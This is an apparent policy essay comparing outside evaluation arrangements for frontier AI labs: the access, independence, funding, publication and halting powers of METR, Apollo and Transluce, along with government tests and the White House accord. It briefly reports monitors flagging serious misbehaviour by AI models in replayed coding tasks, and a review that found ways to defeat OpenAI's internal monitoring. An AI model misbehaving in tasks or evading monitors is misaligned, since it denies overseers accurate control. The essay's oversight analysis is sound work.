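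Critics argue that Altman promised employee-level access and has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, adds that Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees are unlikely to report on those terms that a team ignored an alert.

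In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but if staff believed, even mistakenly, that talking to evaluators was risky, the evaluators would learn less.

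OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It and Transluce have already agreed that they intend to run a broader assessment in early 2027. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it does less to justify terms much worse than those METR had obtained from Anthropic a month earlier. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor, which makes it harder for readers to know how much to trust each report.

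OpenAI says the pilots also support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls for an auditor to check whether controls and monitoring work. The closest match is a second METR project, a broad test of OpenAI's monitors. In November, OpenAI and METR had agreed to this project only in principle because they had not settled its scope.

### Levels of assurance

The word "audit" can mean anything from a few days with a finished model to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

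An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the model is. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a model was dangerous. Making this distinction would help in public announcements, where "independently assessed" can sound like "safe".

Transluce's six weeks belong towards the lower end of such a scale. METR has broader access to Anthropic, but it works on the company's hardware and sees records produced by the company's systems, so a dishonest developer could still mislead it. There is no particular reason to suspect Anthropic of this, but the higher levels are meant to ensure that the public, or a rival, would not have to rely on a developer's honesty.

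Auditors still have to choose what to examine, because the scale covers only the level of assurance. An auditor could confirm with near certainty that a company followed its policy, even if the policy set the threshold far too high. A useful report would state the level of assurance and whether it applies to capability, safeguards or compliance.

### Who can see, publish and stop

The table compares the arrangements that involve an outside evaluator and had begun by December 2026. It omits Illinois's audits, which start later, and New York's law, which does not provide for an auditor.

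| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Timing | Power to publish | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Models that developers choose to submit | Government agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get a covered model | The benchmarking is classified | None |
| AISI tests | Models that developers supply, often without cyber safeguards | Government institute | Before or after release | Yes | None |
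| White House accord | Controls and monitoring, in whatever depth the company agrees | Auditor chosen by the company | Companies to hire one by 31 December 2026 | No commitment; reports go to the board | None; the board committee oversees repairs |
| EU AI Act | Documents, models and source code on request | The Commission or experts it appoints | Mainly once a model is on the market | Subject to confidentiality rules | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
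| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk staff | Unpaid, but invited by Anthropic | From October 2026 | Yes, with narrow redactions it can dispute | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff | Invited by OpenAI | Four months | Two reports, with redactions | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, tests and transcripts | Unpaid; OpenAI approves its staff | Six weeks | Yes, but not about internal models | None; can appeal to a board committee |

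Embedded evaluators cannot halt a model, and the body with the strongest power to do so has no routine presence inside the companies. A developer could narrow this gap by promising in advance to pause a run or a release if its embedded evaluator reported a specified finding. None of the published terms includes such a promise. It would give the evaluator much more influence but make false alarms more disruptive, so the developer and evaluator would have to agree beforehand on how much evidence would justify a pause.

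### Who pays the evaluator

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money". An evaluator paid by a developer may hesitate to upset its customer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is a poor choice by that standard, however good Faculty's staff are.

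Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding are unsettled. Listed companies pay their own financial auditors, as defenders of the arrangement could point out, but those auditors work under professional rules and can face penalties for approving false accounts. AI evaluators have few comparable duties, so rules such as those in AB 1405 are more valuable than they may look.

Non-profit evaluators avoid taking a fee from the developer. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. Transluce also works unpaid, with OpenAI covering the computing costs. Non-profits still depend on developers to invite them back, and donations may not pay for permanent teams in half a dozen companies. A levy on all large developers, with a separate body assigning the evaluators, would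 address both problems but would probably need legislation.

### Secrecy

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the classified American benchmarking as a notable shift away from purely public discussion of AI safety. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model on the test and attackers from learning from it which techniques work. But if the NSA and a developer disagreed about a model, customers and foreign governments might hear only the developer's side.

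The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish which models it had designated as covered and roughly describe the threshold. AISI's report on Zero Energy suggests that a testing body can publish more, since the report included success rates, costs and a long list of caveats without giving attackers a method.

Developers have their own reasons for secrecy, because facts about how they train a model may be relevant to its risks and also valuable to competitors. The best solution so far is to let evaluators describe what they could not see or report. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, apart from omissions it flags, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This means readers don't have to guess whether a company removed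 the worst finding, though they still have to trust METR's judgment of what is important.

One of OpenAI's principles is to allow time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a gap in a monitoring system, as it is for any other unpatched flaw. It is much harder to justify when the finding is that a developer ignored its own policy, because publishing that does not help attackers.

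### Short windows and scarce expertise

Thirty days is enough to run an existing test. At Astra's median time on Zero Energy, a tester could complete 12 runs in sequence in about three weeks, and much faster in parallel. But building the range took five months. A short window works only if testers have hard tests ready before they know what the next model can do, and if the developer leaves itself time to act on the result.

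The companies that asked for a shorter window also had good reasons, because each week of delay costs them sales and keeps a better tool from defenders. Giving testers access during development would satisfy both sides better than a longer wait at the end, because testers could prepare on early versions and repeat only the most important tests on the final one. The executive order allows developers to consult the government about models under development, but it includes no guidance on how early they should do so.

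The number of qualified people is harder to increase. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

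A rough calculation supports him. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's 54,218 replayed coding tasks. Someone picking transcripts at random would have to read about 4,800 for a 95 percent chance of finding even one of these cases. Six people each reading 20 a day would take eight weeks, and many transcripts are far too long to read at that speed. Evaluators therefore use AI models to search the transcripts, which introduces the errors that METR and Redwood reported in August.

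Small teams can still find important problems if they choose where to look. The review that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring took two people three weeks, according to METR. That was enough time because they were looking for ways to defeat a particular system. Six evaluators probably cannot certify that a company is safe, but they have a good chance of showing that a specific claim is false if they can choose which claim to test.

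### Calls for coordinated pacing

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in the essay where he called for a "slower pace" in developing advanced models. The two ideas are connected because rivals that agreed to slow down would not let one another inspect their training runs, but they might admit a third party they all accept.

METR comes closest to being such a party. It had access to the most capable internal models of four rival companies in early 2026, and it now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to study OpenAI's largest RL run. For an agreement on pace, the evaluator would also have to know about every large run and have permission to tell the other companies when one of them had exceeded the limit. Current terms protect that kind of information. Someone would also have to measure capability the same way at every company.

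Zvi reports that OpenAI, after announcing its assessors, released data on the perplexity of its models over time. This is a small step towards a common measure. Others can examine the trend, though they still have to trust OpenAI's measurements.

Agreements among competitors to hold back products can also raise problems under competition law, so companies may want a government to set or at least approve the limits. Trump has shown little interest in doing so. CNBC reports that he praised the AI companies' "tremendous self-policing" and was unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to agree on safety standards and best practices. They can discuss pacing at these meetings, but the accord doesn't oblige them to slow down.
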